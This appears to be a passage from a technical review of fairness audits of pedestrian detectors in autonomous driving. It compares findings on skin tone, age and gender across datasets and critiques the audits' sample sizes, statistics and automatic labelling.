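Three paid online workers labelled each person in the training set as lighter, darker, impossible to tell or not a person. Wilson and colleagues kept a label if at least two of the three agreed, which gave 2,724 lighter and 789 darker pedestrians. They labelled the validation set themselves, finding 387 lighter and 100 darker. Darker pedestrians made up 22 per cent of the first group and 21 per cent of the second, which suggests that the workers and the researchers applied the scale similarly. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out errors that both made.

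They then tested eight versions of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, all trained on COCO. The table gives mean average precision scores for the lighter and darker groups, in that order. The columns differ in how closely a box has to fit:

| People tested | COCO-style AP | IoU of at least 0.5 | IoU of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 59.2 / 54.6 | 92.0 / 91.4 | 67.1 / 55.9 |
| Validation set, nobody partly hidden | 63.5 / 58.7 | 94.9 / 94.8 | 74.6 / 62.1 |
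| Training set | 56.2 / 57.6 | 90.7 / 93.2 | 62.0 / 62.2 |
| Training set, nobody partly hidden | 60.6 / 59.6 | 94.6 / 95.1 | 68.6 / 65.1 |

On the validation set, all eight detectors had a lower COCO-style score for the darker-skinned group. Wilson and colleagues report precision gaps of 4 to 10 points. The average gap is 0.6 points at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 11.2 points at 0.75. The detectors apparently found people in both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. A car can still brake for a person whose box is loose, although it may estimate the person's position less accurately.

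Part of the gap at the strict threshold may come from the labels. BDD100K's boxes for people often include umbrellas and suitcases, while COCO's usually don't, so a detector trained on COCO draws boxes that are too small for BDD100K. If more people in the darker group were carrying something, their boxes would fail the strict threshold more often. The same type of Faster R-CNN had a gap of 9.5 points at that threshold when trained on COCO and 6.3 when trained on BDD100K, which fits this explanation.

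The scores are also in doubt because average precision depends on false alarms, and the paper does not explain how it counted them for each group. If every false alarm counted against both groups, the smaller group would automatically get a lower precision, just as emptier images do. For example, if a detector found 90 per cent of each group in the validation set and raised 40 false alarms, its precision would be 0.90 for the lighter group and 0.69 for the darker one. Comparing miss rates avoids this problem.

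### Occlusion, time of day and training weights

Wilson and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because darker-skinned people were partly hidden more often. It did not, since the gap stayed about the same size when they removed all partly hidden people from the validation set.

Next they split the validation set by time of day, using a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K:

| Time | Lighter / darker people | COCO-style AP | IoU of at least 0.75 |
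|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 297 / 75 | 57.2 / 54.6 | 63.9 / 58.4 |
| Night | 69 / 15 | 43.3 / 50.8 | 41.7 / 53.2 |

At night the gap reverses, and the detector does better on the darker-skinned group. Wilson and colleagues warn that this may be due to the small sample, since one person among 15 changes recall by almost 7 percentage points. They report no evidence that time of day caused the overall gap. The daytime gap alone supports that conclusion, but the night sample is too small to show whether darkness affects the two groups differently.

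They also tested whether the detector did worse on darker-skinned people because they were rarer in the training data. Giving them three times the weight in training raised their score at the strict threshold from 53.5 to 58.3. The lighter-skinned group's score also rose, from 59.8 to 63.4, so the gap shrank only from 6.3 to 5.1 points.

### How much 100 people can show

Wilson and colleagues give their own estimate of the uncertainty. With n people, k models and a probability δ of being wrong, they put the margin of error at

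√(ln(k ÷ δ) ÷ n)

For one model and δ = 0.05, the margin of error is 17 points for the 100 people in the darker group and almost 9 points for the 387 in the lighter group. The gaps between the groups, at 4 to 10 points, are smaller than the darker group's margin alone. Confirming a gap of 5 points would take an estimated 12,000 lighter pedestrians and 4,000 darker ones, about 31 and 40 times as many as the audit had.

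The formula is conservative because it holds for any true score. For a miss rate of 10 per cent measured on 100 people, an ordinary 95 per cent interval is about ±6 points, which is still too wide to confirm a gap of 5 points.

Wilson and colleagues trained each of their own detectors ten times, but as they point out, the spread over those runs reflects only chance in training. It does not show how the scores would change with a different 100 people. The agreement among eight COCO-trained detectors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if a few of the 100 people stood in awkward poses, all eight detectors would have trouble with them.

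None of these eight detectors had trained on BDD100K, so its training set can also be used to test them. It is a better test because it has nearly eight times as many darker-skinned people. On this set, the COCO-style gap reversed to 1.4 points in favour of the darker group. Wilson and colleagues report the reversal in an appendix and suggest that it reflects either sampling error or a large difference between the two sets. When partly hidden people were excluded, a gap of 3.5 points against the darker group returned at the strict threshold, but not at 0.5. Wilson and colleagues write in the main text that the gap persists on the training set, but the results in the appendix support this only for people in full view.

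### Eight detectors on four datasets

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), a larger audit published four years later, ran eight ready-made detectors on 8,311 images. Four are general object detectors (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN), and four detect only pedestrians (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet). The images come from CityPersons (which adds person labels to Cityscapes), the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K.

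Two annotators labelled people as male or female and as adult or child, and a third helped to settle disagreements. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible. This produced 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels, but only 591 of the people were children. For skin tone, Li and colleagues reused the 3,513 training labels from Wilson and colleagues.

The table gives miss rates in per cent, averaged over the eight detectors. A detection counts if its IoU with the person's box is above 0.5.

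| Group | All images | Day | Night | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20.3 | 17.2 | 33.2 | 16.7 | 27.9 |
| Women | 21.5 | 17.3 | 36.6 | 16.4 | 25.7 |
| Adults | 23.8 | 18.8 | 37.7 | 17.9 | 29.1 |
| Children | 43.9 | 41.3 | 63.2 | 39.2 | 50.6 |
| Lighter skin | 30.2 | 27.3 | 47.2 | 25.5 | 45.7 |
| Darker skin | 29.7 | 27.2 | 44.0 | 25.9 | 44.9 |

The detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap appeared with every detector on every dataset and was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations. Li and colleagues attribute the gap largely to size, since children have smaller bounding boxes and detectors miss small boxes more often.

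Whether darkness makes the age gap worse depends on how one measures it. In points, the gap grew from 22.5 by day to 25.5 at night. As a ratio it shrank, because the detectors missed children 2.2 times as often as adults by day and 1.7 times as often at night. Khoshkdahan and colleagues use a third measure, Cohen's h, which compares two rates p₁ and p₂ on a scale that doesn't depend on the number of people:

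h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

By this measure the gap was 0.50 by day and 0.52 at night, which is practically no change.

The sample of children at night is also small. The published miss rates all fit whole numbers of misses out of 71, so there must have been 71 children. Faster R-CNN missed 24 of them, or 34 per cent, with a margin of about 11 points either way. A change of 3 points in the gap could easily be due to chance.

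Women's average miss rate was 0.09 points higher than men's by day and 3.37 points higher at night. All eight detectors missed women at a higher rate than men at night, and the difference was significant for six of them.

For skin tone, the average gap was 0.44 points, with the lighter group missed slightly more often. This average is small because larger gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. The four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, and the difference was significant for three of them. Three of the four pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. The average size of the gap, regardless of direction, was 2.1 points.

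A detector can also have a small gap because it misses most people in both groups. At night, CSP missed 92.2 per cent of lighter-skinned people and 92.4 per cent of darker-skinned people, which made it one of the fairest detectors in that test as measured by the EOD.

### Why the two audits differ on skin tone

The audits differ in almost every choice that could matter:

| | Wilson and colleagues, main result | Li and colleagues |
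|---|---|---|
| Lighter / darker people | 387 / 100 | 2,724 / 789 |
| Part of BDD100K | Validation set | Training set |
| Who judged skin tone | The researchers | Paid workers |
| Score | Average precision, several IoU thresholds | Miss rate, one IoU threshold |
| Detectors | Eight general ones | Four general, four for pedestrians |
| Average result | Darker group 4.6 points worse | Darker group 0.4 points better |

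Most of the disagreement between the two audits disappears when they are compared on the same people and at the same threshold. On the training set, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, Wilson and colleagues' detectors scored 2.5 points higher on darker-skinned people. The general detectors in the later audit also did slightly better on that group. The evidence that detectors do worse on darker-skinned people comes mainly from results at strict thresholds and from a validation set with only 100 people in that group.

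News coverage gave a different impression because the first version of the later audit had a different result. The record of the preprint, now titled *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), dates that version to 5 August 2023. Later that month, a King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), reported that detection was just over 7.5 per cent more accurate for lighter-skinned people, and that low light and low contrast made this bias worse. In the revised results, the average gap is close to zero, with detection slightly more accurate for darker-skinned people. The press release and the revised paper both describe eight detectors and over 8,000 images, so the change probably came from the labels or the scoring rather than from new images.

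One revised version still lists significant skin-tone bias among its findings, just before giving the gap of 0.44 points. The abstract of the journal version, *Bias behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), stresses children and women at night and claims no skin-tone gap.

Later sources still repeat the first result. The OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, lists worse detection of darker-skinned people as a credible risk. Khoshkdahan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that precision is 2.8 per cent lower for darker-skinned people in low light. This number equals the gap that Wilson and colleagues found across the whole validation set (54.6 minus 51.8), which is mostly daylight images, whereas at night they found a gap in the opposite direction.

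### Where the night and rain images come from

Li and colleagues counted all CityPersons and EuroCity-Day images as day and all EuroCity-Night images as night, and used BDD100K's existing labels. As a result, of the people in the night images, EuroCity-Night supplies 79 per cent of those with gender labels and 68 of the 71 children. The pooled day and night images therefore also differ in their mix of countries, cameras and streets.

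Li and colleagues found no significant gender gap in EuroCity-Day, but in EuroCity-Night all eight detectors missed women more often than men. Both datasets come from the same recording project, so comparing them supports a night-time gender gap better than figures pooled across datasets do. Differences in clothing, distance or surroundings could still explain the gap. The images used to compare skin tones all come from BDD100K, but they include only 530 people at night, of whom 119 have darker skin.

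Rain was harder to label. Li and colleagues found too few images of fog and snow to analyse, so they had annotators classify the 5,933 images with labelled pedestrians as rainy or not. This gave 277 rainy images and 3,800 without rain. The other 1,856, almost a third, were left out of the rain test because neither the two annotators nor a third person could classify them.

The missing images were probably mostly dark ones. The average miss rate for adults was 17.9 per cent in the images without rain, compared with 18.8 per cent in all daytime images and 37.7 per cent at night, so few of the images without rain can be night scenes. If night scenes are more common among the rainy images, darkness accounts for part of the increase in misses in rain. With so many dark images missing, the test can't show much about rainy nights, the hardest condition in the Diverse Weather Dataset.

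### People whom nobody could label

Audits also leave out people whose group the annotators can't determine. In the BDD100K training set, annotators gave no skin-tone label to 1,466 (29 per cent) of the 4,979 sufficiently large boxes marked as people. Some of these boxes contained no person, but others showed someone too poorly lit or too well hidden to classify. A detector is likely to have trouble with the same people.

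Exclusion can even reverse a gap in miss rates. Suppose 100 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people are out at night, with half of each group under street lamps. A detector misses 10 per cent of the people under lamps in both groups. Away from the lamps, it misses 40 per cent of lighter-skinned people and 60 per cent of darker-skinned people. The true miss rates are therefore 25 per cent for the lighter-skinned group and 35 per cent for the darker-skinned group.

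Now suppose annotators can label everyone under the lamps, but only 30 of the 50 lighter-skinned people in the dark and none of the 50 darker-skinned people there. Among labelled people, the detector misses 17 of 80 in the lighter group (21 per cent) and 5 of 50 in the darker group (10 per cent). In the audit, the detector would appear to work better for darker-skinned people, although it actually works worse for them.

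Both audits found lower scores for the lighter group at night, so it is worth checking whether darkness mainly removed darker-skinned people from the sample. If it had, their share of labelled people should be lower at night than by day. In Li and colleagues' data, the share is 22.5 per cent both by day (670 of 2,983) and at night (119 of 530). This is some evidence against uneven exclusion, unless darker-skinned people made up a larger share of all pedestrians at night.

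Fog would make pedestrians even harder to label. Li and colleagues note that it can hide skin tone and blur the outlines that annotators use to judge age and gender. An audit could separately report the miss rate for people without these labels under each condition. If that rate were much higher than the rate for labelled people, readers would know that the comparison covers mainly pedestrians who are easier to detect.

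### Why "no significant bias in rain" is weak evidence

In rain, Li and colleagues found no significant skin-tone gap for any of the eight detectors. The published percentages show how few people this result covers. All eight miss rates for the lighter group fit whole numbers out of 124, and all eight for the darker group fit whole numbers out of 37. YOLOX missed 21 of the 124 and 5 of the 37, or 16.9 and 13.5 per cent. The standard error of the gap is

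√(0.169 × 0.831 ÷ 124 + 0.135 × 0.865 ÷ 37) ≈ 0.066

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the gap in YOLOX's miss rates in rain is 3.4 percentage points, plus or minus about 13. YOLOX might miss lighter-skinned people up to 16 points more often than darker-skinned people, or up to 9 points less often. Another detector, CSP, missed 79 per cent of the lighter-skinned group and 89 per cent of the darker-skinned group, and even this 10-point gap was not statistically significant.

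A test comparing groups of 124 and 37 people would usually fail to detect a serious gap in miss rates. If the true rates were 15 and 25 per cent, it would find a significant difference less than a third of the time. An audit would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 15 and 20 per cent.

The daytime comparison by gender is good evidence that YOLOX misses men and women at similar rates. It missed 9.7 per cent of 7,103 men and 9.4 per cent of 5,682 women, a gap of 0.3 percentage points, plus or minus about 1. This gap isn't significant either, but the data rule out any difference larger than about 1.5 points. Auditors who want to claim fairness should choose the largest acceptable gap in advance, such as 3 points, and check that the whole interval around the measured gap lies within it.

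When a group is small, a statistical test can also miss an existing gap. Li and colleagues suggest in a later version of their paper that rain may reduce bias, because three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer show a statistically significant age gap in rain. But for one of those three, PRNet, the age gap grew from 20.4 points without rain to 21.7 in rain. The gap in rain is not significant because the rainy images contain only 20 labelled children, compared with 433 in the images without rain.

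The same mistake affects their results for contrast, the variation in brightness within an image. They divided the images into three contrast levels and counted how many detectors showed statistically significant bias at each. The middle level had the most such detectors, but it had 3,933 images, against 1,163 and 837 for the other two. A gap of the same size is more likely to be significant when there are more images.

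To check whether the shortage of children distorted the age result, Li and colleagues randomly removed up to 80 per cent of the adults. The gap hardly changed, which shows that the larger number of adults did not create it. The check doesn't make the children's miss rate more precise, because every version of the test includes the same 591 children.

### Many tests on the same people

Li and colleagues call a gap significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two groups had equal miss rates, so about one test in 20 gives a significant result even when there is no true difference.

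Their main tables contain 192 such tests: 24 for all images, 48 for day and night, 72 for the three levels of contrast and 48 for rain. If none of the gaps were real, about 10 of the tests would still be significant. The chance of at least one false finding in 24 independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 per cent.

A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the 48 day and night tests, it becomes 0.05 ÷ 48 ≈ 0.001. The table applies it to the gender gap at night, with p-values calculated from the reconstructed counts of 1,702 men and 1,583 women:

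| Detector | Women's extra misses (points) | Approximate p-value | Below 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 4.5 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| ALFNet | 6.1 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| CSP | 5.5 | 0.0010 | Yes, just |
| PRNet | 4.7 | 0.003 | No |
| RetinaNet | 3.5 | 0.004 | No |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.7 | 0.03 | No |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.8 | 0.3 | No |
| MGAN | 0.2 | 0.9 | No |

Three of the six significant results remain significant after correction, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gender gap at night. However, the gap is much smaller for Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, the two detectors with the lowest miss rates at night. The overall age gap is large enough to remain significant under any reasonable correction.

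The correction treats each test as new information, but all eight detectors were tested on the same people. If some of the women happened to be standing in especially dark places, several detectors would miss them together. Agreement among detectors therefore can't replace a second sample of pedestrians. A correction also can't fix the skin-tone test in rain, because stricter thresholds make real gaps in small groups even harder to find.

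Researchers could avoid most of these problems in a follow-up audit by specifying one main comparison beforehand, such as the miss rates of men and women at night, and testing it on a new dataset. A significant result from that test would be stronger evidence than results from another eight detectors on EuroCity-Night.

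## Fairness comparisons that hold distance, size and scene constant

A detector can miss one group of pedestrians more often because it handles that group worse, or because the camera recorded the group in darker, busier or more distant scenes. In this invented example, only the time of day matters:

| | Recall by day | Recall at night | Share recorded by day | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
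| Group A | 90% | 60% | 80% | 84% |
| Group B | 90% | 60% | 50% | 75% |

Group A's overall recall is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 per cent, and group B's is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 per cent. Overall recall differs by 9 points even though the two groups have the same recall as each other by day and at night.

### What adjusting for a condition answers

Adjusting means giving both groups the same mix of conditions:

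adjusted recall of group g = Σ w_c × r_g(c)

Here r_g(c) is the group's recall in condition c, and w_c is the share of that condition in a reference mix. If the reference mix is half day and half night, both groups have an adjusted recall of 75 per cent. The adjusted gap shows whether the detector would find members of both groups equally often in the same conditions.

The unadjusted gap still matters if group B really is on the road more at night, for example because many of its members work night shifts. The detector then misses 25 per cent of group B and 16 per cent of group A, a gap of 9 points. If training on more night images raised night recall to 75 per cent, this gap would halve to 4.5 points, while the adjusted gap would stay at zero. But if group B appears more often in night images only because the camera car visited its neighbourhood after dark, the 9-point gap reflects only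 the recording schedule. Travel surveys could help a tester decide which is the case.

The adjusted gap depends on the reference mix when the gap differs between conditions. If group B's night recall were 50 per cent instead of 60, the adjusted gap would be 2 points with a mix that is 80 per cent daylight and 5 points with one that is half daylight. Testers should therefore also report the gap in each condition.

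Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, recommend adjusted comparisons alongside ordinary ones. An adjusted comparison measures each group against the whole population, reweighted to match that group's conditions. They also warn that adjusting can hide a poorly trained model. If a detector does badly at night only because it was trained on few night images, adjusting for night removes the resulting gap as if darkness itself had caused it. Adjusting also may not help when the way people entered the dataset is biased, as when annotators leave out pedestrians they can't make out.

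Another method is to match individual pedestrians. In *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) used 24,424 records of pedestrians from the CARLA driving simulator. They compared two types of pedestrian at a time, pairing each one of the rarer type with the one of the other type that was most similar in distance, visibility, and size and position in the image. They discarded poorly matched pairs and averaged the differences in segmentation score over the rest. The network's scores differed between pedestrian types, but the type itself explained the difference in only some cases.

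### Skin tone and light in FACET

*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) tested a ready-made DETR detector first on real photographs and then in CARLA. The photographs come from FACET, a fairness dataset of 32,000 images with 50,000 labelled people. FACET is not a driving dataset, but it has labels for lighting and for skin tone on the ten-step Monk scale. Annotators could choose several neighbouring tones for one person, because lighting makes a single tone hard to pick.

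Besides recall and precision, Pathiraja and colleagues defined two measures based on confidence:

- average true positive confidence (ATPC) = mean confidence of the correct detections
- average false positive confidence (AFPC) = mean confidence of the false alarms

A high ATPC and a low AFPC make it easier to discard false alarms without also discarding correct detections of people. In dense simulated fog, some false alarms had a confidence as high as 0.8. Like calibration error, however, ATPC does not account for missed people. Suppose a detector finds ten people in group A with a confidence of 0.9 and ten more with 0.4, while in group B it finds ten with 0.9 and misses the other ten. ATPC is 0.65 for group A and 0.90 for group B, although the detector found twice as many people in group A. ATPC therefore needs to be reported with recall.

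The FACET results on skin tone changed with the selection of images:

| Images | Result |
|---|---|
| All, darkened in steps by computer | Recall and ATPC highest for the lightest skin and lowest for the darkest, at every level |
| 1,000 per skin tone, darkened in the same way | Recall generally higher for lighter skin, no clear difference in ATPC |
| Labelled "well lit" | Better results for lighter skin |
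| Labelled "dimly lit" | Little difference |
| Only images in which all labelled people have the same skin tone | Better results for darker skin, except in ATPC |

Recall here is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so loosely fitting boxes lower it too. The third and fourth rows don't support the idea that poor light widens the gap. For the first two, the researchers darkened images by multiplying every pixel value by a factor between 0 and 1. This adds none of the noise, blur or glare of a night image, so those rows don't test real darkness.

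Pathiraja and colleagues made the selection in the last row so they could assign false alarms to a skin tone. They suggest that the reversal arises because detectors perform differently when people from several groups share a scene. Crowding could also explain it. Suppose three quarters of all people have lighter skin, skin tones mix at random, and half of the images show one person and half show four. The selection then keeps 75 per cent of the single-person images and 32 per cent of the four-person images for the lighter group, but only 25 and 0.4 per cent for the darker group. About 30 per cent of the lighter group's remaining images show four people, compared with under 2 per cent of the darker group's. The real imbalance is probably smaller, because people in one photograph often have similar skin tones. It would still favour the darker group, because people in crowds tend to hide one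 another.

### The same streets with different people

The researchers used CARLA to change the pedestrians without changing the streets. They filled a town with copies of a single figure, chose one kind and strength of weather, and saved a camera image every five seconds, about 1,000 per run. They then repeated the run with other figures, using the same random seeds so that traffic and movements stayed nearly identical. Since each run contained only one kind of pedestrian, they could also assign every false alarm to a group. They used ten figures in all and mostly varied the fog.

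The detector did worse as fog thickened. Gender and skin tone made little difference, but it consistently did worse on small figures such as children. The table shows the largest gaps in average recall, in percentage points:

| Fog strength | Largest gap by gender | Largest gap by body size |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 75% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 2.3 | 5.0 |

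These appear to be gaps between individual figures, because the paper also gives a smallest gap by gender of 0.02 points without fog, and comparing two groups would produce only one gap. Three figures per gender make nine cross-gender pairs, and the largest of nine gaps exaggerates the typical difference. The narrowing in fog does not prove that detection is fairer, since gaps also shrink when a detector misses nearly everyone.

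The main limitation is that the researchers had only one figure for each skin tone, so the test can't separate the effect of skin tone from that of the figure's clothes, hair or build. A thousand images make the score for that figure precise, but they still show only one figure. CARLA's figures also show little skin beyond the face and hands. The researchers suspect that DETR uses the whole body rather than the skin, but they based this on a visual inspection of its attention. The simulator's weather also has faults. For instance, adding cloud darkened the sky but made the scene brighter.

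### Pose, occlusion and the size of a gap

Real photographs offer many more people but less control. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used 34,720 images from 31 European cities, with 194,909 pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall. The dataset labels 17 joints on each person, which of them are hidden, and the direction the body faces. A program worked out each person's pose from the joints. For example, it labelled the legs as apart if a knee bent by more than 12 degrees, or if the legs spread by more than 10 degrees and did not cross lower down.

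The researchers ran eight detectors and then repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, about half of the total. These are average gaps in miss rate at a confidence cut-off of 0.25, with those for large figures calculated from the published changes:

| Missed more often | Compared with | Gap, all figures (points) | Gap, large figures (points) | Cohen's h, all figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
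| Legs together | Legs apart | 6.8 | 6.7 | 0.16 |
| Elbows straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 | 5.5 | 0.12 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.07 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 | 7.7 | 0.15 |

All four gaps remain among large figures, so small figures did not create them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues call the influence of size negligible. That is true for the legs but less true for the side view, where the gap to the front view grows by 40 per cent. The side-view gap matters for safety because people crossing in front of a car are usually seen from the side.

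Hidden joints affected miss rates more than pose did. Miss rates rose by an average of 21.1 points when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 4.7 points for a part of the head. These figures don't isolate the effect of single joints, because a parked car usually hides both legs at once.

With this many people, almost any gap is statistically significant. Miss rates of 22.0 and 22.5 per cent in two groups of 97,000 would give a p-value below 0.01, but Cohen's h would be only 0.01. By convention, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The average pose gaps are all below 0.2, while hidden ankles and knees have a medium effect, at about 0.55.

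Small samples still make h uncertain. With 71 children and thousands of adults, the 95 per cent margin of error is about ±0.23. A small h can also matter greatly for safety. An increase in the miss rate from 1 to 3 per cent gives an h of 0.15, about the same as an increase from 40 to 47 per cent, but the first increase triples the number of people missed.

### Is a child's height a confounder?

The pose study has no age labels, but its repetition on large figures suggests a way to examine the gap of about 20 points between children and adults that Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) found. A tester could compare children and adults whose boxes are equally tall. Whether this is a fair comparison depends on why the boxes differ in height:

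box height in pixels = f × body height ÷ distance

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 2,000, an adult of 1.70 metres at a distance of 30 metres is 113 pixels tall, and a child of 1.10 metres at the same distance is 73. An adult appears that small only at 46 metres. Matching on box height therefore compares a child with an adult 16 metres farther away, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers those 16 metres in 1.2 seconds.

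| Held constant | What the gap shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How much more often the detector misses children where they actually appear |
| Distance | Whether it misses a child more often than an adult in the same place |
| Box height | Whether it recognises children less well than adults who look equally small |

Distance can confound a comparison of children and adults, for instance if the children in a dataset happened to be farther from the camera. Being short, however, is part of being a child, and it puts children at risk because they appear smaller in the image. A safety audit should therefore adjust for distance but not for bounding-box height.

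The comparison at equal box height is still useful for choosing a remedy. Suppose a detector misses 40 per cent of people around 73 pixels tall and 25 per cent of those around 113 pixels, whatever their age. The gap between children and adults is then 15 points at 30 metres and zero at equal box height. A camera with higher resolution would help, but more training images of children probably wouldn't. If a gap remained at equal box height, children's shape, clothing or rarity in the training data would be more likely causes.

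Every figure in the CARLA test moved through the same streets, which comes close to holding distance constant, and the body-size gap remained. Pathiraja and colleagues also report that the gap in confidence disappears for pedestrians close to the car. But they defined "closer" and "farther" by the area of the bounding box, so their comparison holds apparent size constant, not distance. Together, the two results suggest that models do worse on children mainly because children look smaller, though only a handful of figures support this.

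A minimum box height can also hide part of the detection gap between adults and children. With the same camera, the 50-pixel minimum used in the audit by Li and colleagues keeps adults up to 68 metres away but children only up to 44 metres. The remaining children are therefore closer on average and easier to detect. The night-time gender gap in that audit needs the same check for distance.

### Labels from image-text models

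Labelling people by hand limits the size of these audits, so newer ones use a model instead, usually CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. A program cuts a pedestrian out of the image, compares the cut-out with phrases such as "a photo of a young person", and keeps the phrase that fits best. Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues tried this on driving images in *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets* (2023), but their check on Cityscapes covered only 60 large, clearly separated pedestrians.

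In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) extended the method to whole datasets. After removing small pedestrians, they labelled the rest with CLIP and searched for the combinations of attributes with the highest miss rates. They also checked 60 people per label by hand. CLIP's "dark-skinned" label was correct only 55 per cent of the time on Cityscapes, and its "young" label was correct only 42 per cent of the time on the railway dataset RailSem19.

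Wrong labels for people shrink a measured gap just as wrong weather labels do. By the same formula, the share of the true gap that remains is the precision of one label plus the precision of the other, minus 1. The published precisions give these shares:

| Attribute | BDD100K | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Gender | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Skin tone | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
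| Clothing colour | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this by effectively dividing the measured gap by that share. The correction is imprecise because it is based on only 60 checks per label. For skin tone on Cityscapes, the true gap could be 1.6 to 2.7 times the measured one.

On BDD100K, the five weakest slices all consist of people labelled "not blurry", which is odd because sharp figures should be easier to detect. The blur labels are so poor that the share is only 0.19, so the correction multiplies the measured difference by about five. On RailSem19, the corrected miss rate for young, dark-skinned people is given as 100 per cent, but the published difference from the average implies that the formula gave 110 per cent, which is impossible.

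On Cityscapes, the five weakest slices all contain people labelled dark-skinned. The corrected miss rate for this label is 5.9 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for all pedestrians. Nearly half of the labels are wrong, so this is weak evidence of a skin-tone gap, but it is a reason to follow up with human labels.

Other automatic labels have similar limits. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels people in web images, automatic gender labels no longer reliably match human ones when an image is less than 30 pixels on a side. A pedestrian 30 pixels wide is typically about 75 pixels tall, so many of the people in driving audits are too small for reliable gender labels. *Real-time pedestrian attribute recognition with YOLOv8 and ResNet18* (2026) reports 81 per cent accuracy for gender on people absent from the training data. Its accuracy for four age groups was 55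 per cent, compared with the 49.5 per cent it would have scored by always answering "under 30". The youngest group also mixes children with adults in their twenties, so these labels couldn't reveal a gap between children and adults.

### What bad light does to automatic labels

As with weather labels, the correction fails if the labels and the detector tend to be wrong about the same people, and bad light can cause both errors. *TrustSkin* (2025), a study of facial analysis, notes that lighting and the camera sensor influence skin-tone labels. If a labelling model mislabels people in shadow as dark-skinned, the "dark" slice will include people who are hard to detect because of the shadow, not their skin tone.

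Suppose there are 1,000 lighter-skinned and 200 darker-skinned pedestrians, with a fifth of each group in shadow. A detector misses 10 per cent of people in good light and 30 per cent of those in shadow, so it misses 14 per cent of each group. Now suppose the model that labels skin tone marks half of the lighter-skinned people in shadow as dark-skinned. The "dark" slice then has 300 people, of whom the detector misses 58, or 19 per cent. The "light" slice has 900, of whom it misses 110, or 12 per cent. The mislabelling alone creates a gap of 7 points, and dividing that gap by 0.67, the share of the "dark" slice that is actually darker-skinned, enlarges it to 11.

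Gannamaneni and colleagues include terms for such linked errors in their full equation but omit them in practice because estimating them takes too much manual work. They also report one precision figure per label and dataset, without separating day from night. Clothing labels look especially risky in the dark. CLIP correctly labelled only 30 per cent of brightly dressed people on BDD100K, though it did no better on Cityscapes, which was recorded by day.

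A tester could check a sample of labels separately for day, night and rain, and correct the results for each condition using the label precision measured in it. Where video exists, the tester could label each person from the frame in which they are best lit and still test the detector on the dark frames. *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors* describes a way to account for visibility without labelling people's light conditions by hand. The method uses synthetic images to train a classifier only on factors such as occlusion and contrast, then looks for pedestrians who should be detectable but whom the detector misses. If one group were overrepresented among these missed pedestrians, poor visibility would be a less likely explanation.

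A car may detect all pedestrians equally well and still yield to some less often than others. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests whether language models and image-text models show such a bias, which is known from human drivers. Miss rates can't reveal this bias, because it affects pedestrians the system has already detected.

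## What vehicles in use show about weather and darkness

A benchmark counts the pedestrians that a detector misses in recorded data. On a public road, a miss leads to a crash only if the planning software, the brakes and any human driver also fail to compensate. Crashes and breakdowns of vehicles in use show how the whole system performs and what harm its failures cause. But they seldom show which part failed, and operators rarely publish how many miles they drive in each kind of weather.

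### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which a car using FSD had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

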